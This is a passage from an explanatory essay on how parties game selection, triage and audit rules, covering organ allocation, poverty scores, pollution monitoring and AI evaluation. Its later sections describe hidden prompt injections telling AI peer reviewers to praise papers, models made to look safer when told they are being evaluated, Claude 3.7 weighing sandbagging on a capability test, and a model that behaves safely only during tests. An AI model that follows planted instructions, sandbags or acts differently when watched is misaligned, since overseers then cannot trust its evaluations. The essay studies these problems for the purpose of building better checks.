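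ETS's president, Nancy Cole, said at the time that there was no evidence of compromised results. According to *ETS and Test Cheating*, by the advocacy group FairTest, she later admitted in a deposition that one or two people with good memories could have given a later examinee a substantial advantage. ETS suspended the test for a week, offered it less often in 1995 and began rotating several question pools. It also sued Kaplan, which agreed in 1998 to pay $150,000 and stop reproducing questions (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*).

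The problem had returned by 2002, when The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* reported that students in China, South Korea and Taiwan had posted memorised questions online and that an unknown number had dramatically improved their verbal scores.

### Exposure control

Exposure control limits how often a test shows each question. In Sympson and Hetter's 1985 method, the test still finds the most informative question but asks it only with a preset probability, and otherwise moves on to the next best. If the greedy rule would show a question to 60% of examinees and the testers want at most 20% to see it, they would set the probability at about one third. Every rejection sends examinees to other questions, so the testers have to adjust all the probabilities together through repeated simulations.

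An overall limit on the share of examinees who see a question can still let everyone at some ability levels see it. If only the strongest fifth of examinees reach a very hard question, all of them can see it without breaking a 20% limit. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security* cites a simulation where this nearly happened. Later methods set separate limits for each level of ability.

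Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026), in *S2A3*, add more chance for the Duolingo English Test. Their test picks each question at random, with a probability proportional to

$$w r^{\beta},$$

where $r$ is the information the test expects from the question and $w$ is a weight that holds down questions it would otherwise show too often. With equal weights, $\beta = 0$ makes every question equally likely, and a very large $\beta$ brings back the greedy rule. In 100,000 simulated sessions, no question reached more than 1.24% of examinees overall, or 6% at any level of ability. The estimates still correlated with true ability at between 0.83 and 0.90. Sharpnack and colleagues, who all work at Duolingo, didn't compare this with a test without exposure control, so their results don't show how much accuracy it costs.

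Exposure control does little against deliberate failure, because the examinee needs easy questions but doesn't need to know which ones will come up. Cui and colleagues' simulated test chose at random among the 25 most informative questions and limited each question's exposure to 20%, yet deliberate failure still inflated scores.

### Adaptive benchmarks for language models

Researchers also use this method to test language models with fewer questions, and several versions appeared in 2025 and 2026. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) favours questions whose difficulty is close to the model's estimated ability, and *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends the method to answers with continuous scores. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen questions estimated a model's score on three safety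 benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 questions, however, random choice did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks they studied.

Deliberate early failure should be less of a worry in benchmarks, because a run normally records one answer per question and doesn't allow revision. Exposure of the questions could be a bigger worry, because if the questions and their estimated difficulties are public, a developer can calculate which ones a model of a given ability is likely to get and train on those.

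Each answer also has more effect on the score. HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks, had 296 questions, so each of ten adaptive answers stands in for about 30. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that the selected questions are informative but not representative, so the operator has to predict the full score with a statistical model. A few manipulated answers would distort that prediction too.

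Fonseca Rivera and colleagues come closest to testing such methods against a strategic examinee. They made models look safer than usual by telling them that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The researchers then used a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a model's pattern of answers is given its estimated ability. For example, a model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones looks suspicious.

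At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic caught at least 80% of the runs in which a model was extra cautious only about one type of harm or only after a trigger phrase, but just 35% of the runs in which it was cautious about everything. Comparing a 40-question estimate with the model's past ability caught 84% of the generally cautious runs. Together, the two checks caught at least 94% of each kind of run.

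These results may not carry over to adaptive tests, because the person-fit check used a fixed set of 196 questions. If an ideal adaptive test gave the model a 50% chance on every question, every sequence of ten right and wrong answers would have the same probability, 1 in 1,024, and none would look suspicious. Real tests don't keep the chance at exactly 50%, especially at the start, so some signal would remain. The models also made no attempt to avoid detection, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether these checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

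### Greedy auctions and critical payments

*Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* (Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, 2002) shows that a greedy rule whose choices depend on earlier ones can be strategyproof. The result applies to auctions in which people bid for bundles of items and every bidder is single-minded, meaning that they want one particular bundle and have no use for only part of it.

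The rule divides each bid by the square root of the number of items in the bundle. It then considers the bids from highest to lowest result, accepting each one whose bundle doesn't overlap with a bundle it has already accepted. The rule is monotone, meaning a winner who bids more for the same bundle, or the same amount for a smaller part of it, still wins. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, called the critical payment.

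Suppose P wants four items and values them together at 10, while Q wants only one of the four and values it at 6. P's score is $10/\sqrt{4} = 5$ and Q's is 6, so Q wins and P is blocked. Q pays 5, the bid that would have tied with P. If P bids 13 instead, its score rises to 6.5 and it wins, but it must pay 12 for items it values at 10. Q can't gain by bidding less than 6 either, because its payment stays at 5 as long as it wins, and if it bids below 5 it loses an item it values at 6.

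A bidder's own bid therefore determines only whether the bidder wins, while the other bids set the price. An honest bid wins exactly when the bundle is worth more to the bidder than the price.

Without payments, P could bid 13, or 1,000, and win for free. A monotone rule then encourages exaggeration, since a higher report can only help. Changing the formula wouldn't fix this. If everyone wants a place and lying carries no penalty, a party will lie whenever a false report would get it selected and its honest report would not. A rule without payments is therefore strategyproof only if a party's own report never affects whether it is selected, and such a rule can't use the report to judge how much the party needs or deserves a place.

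## Overstating urgency in triage

Triage serves the most urgent cases first when there isn't room for all of them, so each successful false claim of urgency takes a place from someone else.

### How false claims displace true ones

Suppose a clinic has ten places and ten urgent patients. If everyone reports honestly, the clinic treats all ten. Now twenty non-urgent patients also report the top score. Thirty patients are tied for ten places, and if the clinic breaks the tie at random, it treats only 3.3 urgent patients on average. With $k$ places, $u$ urgent patients and $f$ false claims, the average is

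$$\frac{ku}{u+f},$$

as long as at least $k$ patients report the top score.

The first few false claims do the most harm. One lowers the average number of urgent patients treated from 10 to 9.1, while the twentieth lowers it by only 0.11. Catching ten of twenty liars therefore recovers less than half of the loss, since the ten remaining false claims still reduce the average to five.

In contests between AI developers, the one with the better model could often keep its place by raising the model's score. In triage, urgent patients already have the top score, so they can't report a higher one to stay ahead of patients who exaggerate. Breaking ties by waiting time instead of by lottery gives people a reason to join the queue before they need treatment.

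### Intensive care and American livers

Organ allocation provides some of the best evidence, because the rules are public and the doctors who want organs for their patients supply the inputs. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) studied a change in the American rules for allocating livers. Until 1 March 2002, a patient in intensive care moved ahead of every patient outside it in the same local area. From then on, priority depended on the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which combines three blood test results, and a stay in intensive care no longer counted.

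Snyder compared the 5,221 transplants in the year before the change with the 5,368 in the year after. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%. The average MELD score at transplant, which is higher for sicker patients, rose from 18.3 to 20.0, so better health can't explain the fall. The share fell most where several transplant centres shared an area.

| | Areas with one centre | Areas with several centres |
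|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, before | 13.8% | 26.8% |
| Recipients from intensive care, after | 10.4% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD score of those recipients, before | 29.4 | 26.0 |
| Average MELD score of those recipients, after | 30.7 | 31.3 |

The only transplant centre in an area gains little by moving a patient up the waiting list, because the patient it displaces is usually its own. Centres with local rivals used to put healthier patients in intensive care, and largely stopped when doing so no longer helped them get livers.

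Even so, Snyder found no sign that the livers had gone to the wrong people. If centres had been diverting them to healthier patients, the average MELD score at transplant should have risen more in competitive areas once the practice ended. The estimated difference per additional centre was close to zero, with an upper limit of 0.66 points. Snyder explains that each centre moved its own sickest patients up, so the false claims largely cancelled out. Widespread manipulation can therefore do little to change who gets a liver, although it still fills intensive care beds with people who don't need them.

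Snyder cautions that the results don't prove that competition caused the gaming, since areas with several centres may differ in other ways. The data also can't distinguish unnecessary admissions, which change a patient's treatment, from admissions that existed only on paper. Snyder cites press reports alleging paper admissions at the University of Illinois, where some intensive care patients supposedly spent weekends at home and one was supposedly having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. The university paid $2 million over the affair.

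*Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage 'gaming' of the waiting list?* (Scanlon, Hollenbeak and colleagues, 2004) found a similar pattern for hearts. Centres with more competition listed more patients in the most urgent category until 1999, when new rules made the criteria clearer. After that, the association was no longer statistically significant.

### False dialysis reports in Germany

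Germany adopted the MELD score for allocating livers in 2006, replacing a system that relied more on clinical judgement. The score is calculated from three blood values, which are harder to manipulate than the choice of ward, but it has a special rule for dialysis, which cleans the blood when the kidneys fail. Dialysis changes the level of creatinine, one of the three values, so the calculation sets creatinine at 4.0 mg/dl for any patient who has had at least two sessions in the past week, as *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics* explains.

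The standard formula multiplies the natural logarithm of creatinine by 9.57. Going from a normal value of 1.0 to 4.0 therefore adds

$$9.57 \times \ln 4 \approx 13$$

points, on a scale from 6 to 40. A doctor could add them without touching a blood sample, by reporting dialysis that never took place.

In July 2012 the Bundesärztekammer, the German Medical Association, helped set up a task force after evidence emerged of manipulated patient data in Göttingen and Regensburg. Auditors then inspected all 24 liver transplant centres. The German government described their method in a reply to parliament, *Überprüfung der Transplantationszentren in Deutschland durch die Prüfungskommission* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2014). The auditors first used treatment records and bills to check whether reported dialysis had taken place. If it had, they checked whether the patient had a medical reason for it. The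 two checks distinguish falsified records from unnecessary treatment, which Snyder's data couldn't do.

The auditors examined the files of 1,180 recipients, mostly from 2010 and 2011, when German surgeons transplanted 2,303 livers from deceased donors. They found serious violations and signs of systematic and deliberate misreporting at Göttingen, Leipzig, Münster and Munich's Rechts der Isar hospital, according to DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported that Münster rejected the allegations, and that 15 other centres had committed minor breaches but were not suspected of deliberate misreporting.

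The auditors found manipulated data for 38 patients in Leipzig, according to the Sächsische Landesärztekammer, Saxony's medical association. Junge Welt's *Organspendeskandal größer als gedacht* (2013) reports at least 60 irregular cases in Göttingen, or 40% of those examined. That figure comes from the magazine Der Spiegel and includes mistaken diagnoses of need and other breaches as well as manipulation.

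These numbers can't be combined into a national rate, because the auditors started with samples and checked more files where they found repeated violations. As a result, they covered every transplant in Rostock but only 10% of those in Berlin. They also made no before-and-after comparison like Snyder's, so the audits don't show how many sicker patients lost a liver or what happened to them. The auditors did not determine criminal guilt, which was a matter for prosecutors.

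After the scandal, the authorities agreed on regular inspections of every centre, even those not under suspicion, and created an office that takes anonymous reports. The law allows unannounced inspections, but the liver centres got about a day's notice. Hanover's medical school added a doctor to its listing decisions to meet a new "six-eyes" requirement, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft.

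By November 2015 the auditors had covered 126 transplant programmes for various organs, according to the Bundesärztekammer's *Jahresbericht 2014/2015 der Prüfungskommission und der Überwachungskommission* (2015). The German hospital federation, the Deutsche Krankenhausgesellschaft (2018), reported that later audits still found systematic irregularities in Cologne's heart programme and Frankfurt's liver programme.

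### Changing the treatment to change the rank

A doctor can also raise a patient's priority with an accurate record. Before October 2018, the US system for allocating donor hearts had three tiers, and *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* reports that most candidates were in the highest. The new rule created six tiers and gave second-highest priority to patients who met strict criteria and had an intra-aortic balloon pump, a temporary device that supports the heart. Stable patients with a durable implanted pump dropped to the fourth tier.

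*Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compares high-urgency candidates from the four years before the change with those from 2019 to early 2023, excluding patients on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. The share with a balloon pump rose from 12% to 42%. The reported measures of the candidates' health changed much less. For example, the share with pulmonary hypertension rose from 65% to 67%, and the share needing drugs that strengthen the heartbeat rose from 39% to 47%.

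This looks like a change in treatment in response to the rule, but its size is uncertain. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the rule also redefined which patients count as high-urgency, and no group was unaffected by it. Some of the increase may also have been medically justified. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* mentions the suggestion that doctors' bias explains the increase, but it also mentions that the pump is easy to use and that some patients can walk around with it.

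Most patients with restrictive, hypertrophic or congenital heart disease were in the fourth tier when they joined the list but in the second when they received a heart. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* attributes this to balloon pumps, although critics of the rule had warned that such devices generally don't benefit these patients. If a pump does nothing for a patient except improve their rank, using it is manipulation in the sense used here. But the records don't show whether a doctor used a pump for that reason or expected it to help.

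The outcomes don't settle the question either. Among the high-urgency candidates compared, deaths on the waiting list fell from 19% to 7%, but the average wait also fell from 71 days to 19, so candidates spent less time at risk of dying on the list. Three-year survival after transplant barely changed, from 86% to 85%.

Officials have since adjusted the rule so that patients with a durable pump move up to the third tier after six years and to the second after eight. *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* reports objections that these waits are too long because the devices can cause complications in the meantime.

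### Exceptions and review boards

Fixed criteria will miss some urgent patients, so American heart centres can ask a regional review board for an exception. The 2018 rule added tiers partly to reduce the number of exceptions, but their share rose to about 30–40% of listings, according to *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*. The boards approve over 95% of requests, and most of the rest succeed on appeal. They review requests retrospectively, so a patient may receive a heart before the board has decided, and a later refusal can't give that heart to anyone else.

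A high approval rate could mean that the boards are lenient or that the requests are justified. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* compared waiting-list deaths among candidates with exceptions and those who met the standard criteria, using data from November 2018 to December 2022. In the top two tiers, candidates with exceptions died less often, which suggests leniency, but in the third and fourth tiers they died more often. Candidates with exceptions in the top two tiers still had much higher mortality than patients in lower tiers, so moving them down would also have misplaced them. The paper concludes that exceptions were roughly in the right tiers.

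A limit on exceptions per centre would make doctors save them for the patients who need them most, but it would also penalise a centre that happened to have many unusual patients. None of these studies tests such a limit.

### Colombia's poverty score

A poverty score works like a triage score when it decides who gets help first. In the 1990s Colombia introduced a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor), based on household interviews about housing, education and income. Urban families qualified for subsidised health insurance if they scored 47 or less. Local officials ran the interviews and entered the answers.

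Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities. The central government explained the eligibility formula to local officials sometime after July 1997. From 1998 on, far fewer people scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over the following years. Camacho and Conover found no such gap when they applied the same formula to general household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain a benefit by lying.

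The researchers also searched for families in the same municipality and month with nearly identical answers. They flagged about 415,000 people, 97% of whom scored below the threshold, compared with about half of respondents in the 1993 survey. One municipality had supposedly interviewed around 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day and given every one a score of 31.

When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most of them matched. The cheaters had usually changed the answers rather than the scores, so checking the arithmetic would not have caught them. The 45,000 interviews also shared one supervisor and one data-entry worker, which suggests that officials were responsible, not thousands of families lying separately. The drop at 47 was larger before close mayoral elections, which is consistent with politicians trading eligibility for votes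 but doesn't prove it.

Camacho and Conover estimate very roughly that 3 million people had their scores changed, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. Eligibility depended on a threshold rather than a fixed number of places, so these people didn't displace others one for one. The harm was that spending equal to about 7% of the health and social security budget could have gone to people who qualified. The researchers acknowledge that some of those who gained may have been in need.

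Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003, kept the new formula secret and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Families can also manipulate their scores themselves, as McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found at a benefit threshold in Georgia.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

When an AI system does the sorting, a party can try to influence the system as well as the facts. A language model receives both its instructions and the document it must assess as text, and can't reliably distinguish between them. An author can therefore hide an instruction in the document, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

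In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in scientific manuscripts. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv. The instructions were in white or tiny text that a person wouldn't notice. Ten papers contained an instruction to give a positive review, three an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the review, which was to praise the paper's novelty and mention only minor, easily fixable weaknesses.

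One experiment that Lin cites raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99 by inserting hidden text. If one of three reviewers relied entirely on such a model, a similar increase in that reviewer's score would raise the paper's average by about 0.9 points. But in Lin's own trial, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a critical review, and Lin documents no case in which they changed whether a paper was accepted. The count of 18 is a minimum, since authors can delete the text before they make a paper public.

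The authors' intentions are unclear. One planned to withdraw the paper, and another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin objects that a real trap would ask for something useless to the author, such as a review of a different paper. But many of the instructions were nearly identical, so some authors may have copied them without much thought.

Journals can detect hidden text by comparing the text stored in a file with what software reads from an image of the page. Elsevier bans AI in peer review, but a ban protects honest authors only if reviewers obey it. Springer Nature allows limited use if the reviewer discloses it. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave every paper an official AI review alongside the human ones. The AI review contains no score, so hidden text can't directly raise a paper's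 rank, though it could still influence the people who read the review.

### Inflated vulnerability reports

Software maintainers also do triage. They put reports of security vulnerabilities at the front of the queue because attackers might exploit the flaws, and someone has to investigate each report before dismissing it. AI has made convincing reports very easy to write. In the formula for the clinic, $f$ can therefore grow almost without limit while the maintainers' time, $k$, stays the same.

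The developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had paid for vulnerability reports since 2019. They had already taken measures against AI-written reports before they stopped paying at the end of January 2026. ITPro reports that seven submissions had arrived within sixteen hours and twenty since the start of the year. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability.

LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program* quotes a post in which curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, complained of the time and mental strain it took to disprove worthless reports. He also felt that many reporters were acting in bad faith and trying to twist whatever they found into a critical vulnerability, though some may have believed an AI model's output. These accounts don't show that the worthless reports delayed the repair of a real vulnerability, which would be the equivalent of an urgent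 patient losing a place in the queue.

Rejecting everything written with AI would throw away useful work. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026), Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. Nobody can determine exactly what share of the AI-generated reports are nonsense. Ending the payments reduces the reward for an inflated claim without requiring anyone to work out who wrote it. But it also means no longer paying people who find real vulnerabilities, and when a report takes almost no effort to produce, the hope of credit for a discovery may be enough to keep the false ones coming.

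## Avoiding selection for audit

When selection leads to an inspection, parties want to avoid being selected. If auditors follow a public rule of checking the highest risk scores first, they never check a report just below the cutoff, however false it is. Unlike developers, who gain by raising their scores, these parties gain by lowering them. The parties most likely to lie are therefore those whose true scores are just above the cutoff, because they need the smallest understatement to avoid an audit.

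Hiding information can bring a benefit besides avoiding an audit. A factory that reports fewer accidents looks safer to its customers as well as to inspectors. An audit rule can make these two motives conflict by treating favorable reports as suspicious. Tax offices can do this, since reporting less income lowers a person's tax but can trigger an audit.

### The audit cutoff

Economists used to model tax evasion as a gamble with the same chance of detection whatever the taxpayer reported. *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1985) compared random audits with an audit cutoff, under which the tax office audits everyone who reports less than a certain income and nobody else. It found that random audits are "weakly dominated", meaning a cutoff rule always does at least as well.

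Suppose five people have the incomes in the next table, in thousands of dollars, and owe 25% of their income in tax. Anyone caught lying about their income loses more than the lie would have saved.

| True income | Report when the office audits everyone below 60 | Report when the office audits the two lowest reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | just over 40 |
| 80 | 60 | just over 40 |
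| 100 | 60 | just over 40 |
| Tax collected (75 if all are honest) | 60 | about 45 |

With a fixed cutoff of 60, the two highest earners report 60 and escape an audit. The two lowest earners tell the truth because they will certainly be audited. The last column shows a greedy rule with a budget of two audits. The greedy rule's cutoff depends on what other people report, so the three highest earners only have to stay above the second-lowest report.

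The fixed cutoff collects more, but the office must be prepared to do more audits. If all five people reported less than 60, it would have to audit all five instead of two.

In both columns the auditors examine the two poorest people and find nothing wrong. An office that judged compliance by its audit results would conclude that everyone was honest. *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech article on this research, points out that only people with no incentive to lie face an audit.

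These audits recover no money, so the office would do better to cancel them once the reports are in. If taxpayers expected that, the threat of an audit would stop working. Reinganum and Wilde therefore assume that the office commits in advance to carrying them out.

Their result on honesty is narrower than their comparison with random audits. They show that cutoff rules are the cheapest way to get truthful reports if taxes and fines are lump sums. People above the cutoff then owe the same amount whatever they earn, so they save nothing by understating their income. Under the proportional tax in the example, understating does save them money, and all three high earners end up paying 15.

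Reinganum and Wilde don't claim that a cutoff is the best possible policy. According to Caltech, Kim Border and Joel Sobel later found more efficient schemes in which the chance of an audit falls as reported income rises. Their analysis also makes strong assumptions, namely that audits always reveal the truth, that taxpayers are indifferent to risk, and that the tax office can set taxes and fines as well as audits.

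Reinganum and Wilde also worked with Michael Graetz on a model in which the office doesn't commit to an audit rule in advance and audits only when it expects to gain. Suppose an audit costs 1 and catching a liar brings in 5. The office is then willing to audit some low reports and skip others only if exactly one in five is false. If 80 people really have low incomes, 20 others must falsely report one. When 40 high earners are willing to lie, half of them do, and when 80 are willing, a quarter do. Adding potential cheats therefore changes neither the number of lies nor the number of audits, at least in this simple version with two income levels.

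### Pollution on unwatched days

A public inspection schedule can create the same opportunity as a cutoff, because everyone can see which days nobody will check. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in the air, but many of its monitoring sites used to sample only one day in six, on dates the agency published before the year began.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites that were monitored one day in six. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, roughly the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. It stayed level across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth.

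A six-day cycle doesn't line up with the week, so ordinary work patterns can't easily explain the drop. Zou found no drop where nobody had a reason to cheat, either around sites that sampled every day or around more than 800 sites that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When the authorities retired a one-in-six-day site, the drop around it disappeared. Pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and barely changed on the others, which suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on monitored days instead of moving them to other days.

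The gap exceeded 7% when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and it almost vanished when the air had recently been clean. Local governments also have a stake in the result, because a county that fails the standard faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal highway money. Zou found that they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. The increase amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings. These extra warnings show that some officials took the schedule into account, but there are too few to explain the whole gap.

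At sites sampled every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. This suggested that doubling the frequency from one day in six to one in three might remove most of the problem. Monitoring a site one day in six costs about $21,000 a year, compared with about $41,000 for daily monitoring.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's later *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) complicates this. It analysed the years 2014 to 2020 and found pollution about 9% higher on unmonitored days at the one-in-three-day sites, but its result for the one-in-six-day sites was inconclusive. It covered different years from Zou's study and measured pollution differently. Zou used lightly processed satellite data, while the inspectors used estimates that combined satellite data with weather records and monitor readings. There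 are no monitor readings on unmonitored days, so part of the 9% could come from the estimation method.

The inspectors also found pollution about 4% higher when daily sites were offline. This can't be due to a published calendar, since daily sites have no scheduled days off. They suggest that a local agency could plan maintenance for a day when it expects dirty air. Agencies generally have to submit only 75% of their scheduled readings, and the EPA checks few of the reasons they give for gaps. In one audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, EPA staff examined about 20 data points, while the inspectors estimate that the agency had submitted some 446,000 for fine particles alone.

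The inspectors found no proof of misconduct at any particular site. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the inspectors. It nevertheless stopped posting the calendar in December 2024.

Even a small gap can push a site over a legal limit if it is already close. Of the 173 sites where the inspectors found worse air on offline days, 31 would go from meeting the standard to failing it if the official figures included the difference.

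### Inspecting fish sellers in Chile

Zou had to infer a response from satellite data, whereas Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, ran a randomised trial of audits on vendors who sold fish illegally in Chile. They sent mystery shoppers every day to see who was still selling when no inspector was present.

Audits on a predictable schedule reduced illegal sales less than unpredictable audits did. Frequent audits were also less effective, because vendors learned faster how to avoid fines. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak recorded the defensive methods that vendors adopted, and the order in which those methods spread fits their model of learning.

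Zou's results on frequency were the opposite, since the gap was smaller where monitors ran more often. This may be because an air monitor collects its sample without revealing anything new to the factory, while a vendor who meets an inspector can see what the inspector looks for and what the inspector misses.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak report that a campaign aimed at consumers achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme. The campaign was almost as cost-effective and easier to run, and the government chose to expand it.

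### Repeated compliance audits

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate the same problem for companies that must report repeatedly on their AI systems. Each run has 12 rounds, representing six years of the twice-yearly reports that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires from very large platforms.

In every round the company reports a share $\hat m$, such as the proportion of its decisions that meet some standard, and the number of cases $n$ behind it. In an audited round, the auditor learns the true share $m$ and flags the report if

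$$|\hat m - m| > \epsilon + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat m(1-\hat m)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard error of a share. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a band that would contain about 95% of honest samples. The term $\epsilon$ is any extra tolerance the regulator allows, which is zero in the main experiments.

For a report near 50%, the tolerance is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. A company that wants to overstate its share by 5 points can avoid detection by lying only in rounds that nobody audits, or by basing its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. The second method works even if the auditor examines every round, because a 5-point gap is within the 9.8-point tolerance.

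Burnat and Davidson compared two remedies with a basic policy of auditing every third round. The first keeps that schedule and also flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases. The second, escalation, starts by auditing the fifth and ninth rounds, and audits every later round once it finds a gap of more than 4 points. The company knows the schedule under all three policies.

| How the company overstates by 5 points | Every third round | With a minimum of 500 cases | Escalation |
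|---|---|---|---|
| In every round, with 1,000 cases | Caught in round 3 | Caught in round 3 | Caught in round 5 |
| Only in unaudited rounds | Never caught | Never caught | Never caught |
| In every round, with 100 cases | Never caught | Caught in round 3 | Never caught |

The minimum sample size prevents the second way of avoiding selection but not the first. It also flags a company that really does have only 300 cases to report. The number of cases needed to detect a false rate depends on how far it is from the true one. At a rate of 50%, detecting a 5-point gap takes at least 385 cases, and detecting a 1-point gap takes more than 9,600.

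Escalation's benefit is harder to see in the table. Against a company that lies in every round, it leaves four false reports unaudited instead of eight. But a company that lies only between audits never triggers it, and because escalation starts with two audits, ten false reports go unaudited, two more than under the basic policy. With the smaller sample, the gap triggers extra audits, but the auditor then finds it within the tolerance eight times in a row. Burnat and Davidson didn't test a rule that pools reports, but pooling those eight would give 800 cases and a tolerance of about 3.5 points, enough to expose the lie if the samples were independent.

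They also simulated a company that calculates its share in five defensible ways each round and reports the highest. This is the same best-of-$N$ advantage found in model arenas. With a spread of 4 points between the calculations, the average overstatement in audited rounds was 4.5 points. Audits every third round usually caught it, because the gap varied and eventually became large enough to flag.

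More audits also mean more false alarms. With four audits, an honest company whose figures contained ordinary sampling error had a 16.5% chance of being flagged at least once. A standard statistical correction reduced this to 4% but delayed detection of the five-way calculation by 1.5 rounds on average.

All the data are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson chose the 5-point lie and the two sample sizes so that the escapes would work. They did not model payoffs, so the results show which lies a given policy would miss but not which a company would find worthwhile. The simulated auditor also knows the exact truth, which makes detection easier than it would be in practice.

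### Showing the auditor a different system

A company can submit an accurate report and pass every test if the system the auditor examines isn't the one its customers use. The standard example is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software could recognise an emissions test and temporarily switch to a lower-emission mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and also mentions smartphones that raise their performance during common benchmarks. HP printers accepted other companies' ink during testing but later rejected it after a software update that HP had programmed to take effect only after several months.

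These cases don't depend on knowing the inspection date. An unannounced test still fails if the software can detect it. In the printers, a delay was enough without detecting the test.

An AI company could make a similar switch after an audit for discrimination. Suppose a lender's model handles 1,000 possible applicants from each of two groups. The auditor asks for its decisions on 100 from each group and finds that it approves half of each. The lender then replaces the model with one that makes the same decisions for those 200 people, but approves everyone else in the first group and nobody else in the second. Approval rates are now 95% and 5%, but repeating the audit with the same 200 people would find no difference between the groups.

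An audit is manipulation-proof if its conclusion holds for every model that could have given the same answers. The number of questions needed depends on which kinds of model the lender may use. If the law allowed only a single pass mark on a credit score from 0 to 100, the auditor could find it with seven questions, each halving the remaining possibilities, and would then know every decision. A flexible model can fit any set of answers and still make any decision about applicants the auditor didn't ask about. In the example, if the auditor asks about only a tenth of each group, the groups' approval rates could still differ by 90 percentage points.

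Auditors of flexible models must therefore either query the model about nearly everyone or confirm separately that the model they tested is the one in use. For unreleased models, Arena tries to do the second by requiring written confirmation that the tested and released versions are identical.

### AI models that recognise a test

Substitution can happen with a single model if it behaves differently under test, and nobody has to plan it. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms in which the researchers wanted to prevent fast replication, so they measured the replication rate in certain test periods. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those periods and quickly the rest of the time. A model can be said to "recognise" a test if its behaviour changes with signs that distinguish tests from ordinary use, even without any understanding or intent.

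Some AI tests have a cutoff that a model can stay below by deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 took a biology test whose documentation stated that a score above 50% would prevent deployment. In its written reasoning, the model identified the situation as a test and considered giving some wrong answers to stay below the cutoff, but it then submitted the correct ones. Where sandbagging is possible, a score shows only the minimum skill a model has, so a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks greater skill.

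In 2025 Kovařík and colleagues described models' scores on benchmarks of evaluation awareness as "not particularly impressive", but expected the scores to improve. A model that could detect an evaluation unaided might make itself look safer than usual, as models did when instructed to in an experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

Kovařík and colleagues use a simple game to work out what tests can still reveal. In the game, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes code with a security flaw during them. Customers then use it 10,000 times. An assistant that inserted flaws at a fixed rate of 1% would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing, so the tests would seem very reliable.

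Now suppose that the assistant acts as if it wanted to insert as many flaws as possible after release. If it can recognise every test, it writes safe code until then and the tests reveal nothing about its later behaviour. If it can't distinguish tests from real use at all, it must insert flaws at the same rate $p$ in both. The expected number of flaws that reach customers is

$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p,$$

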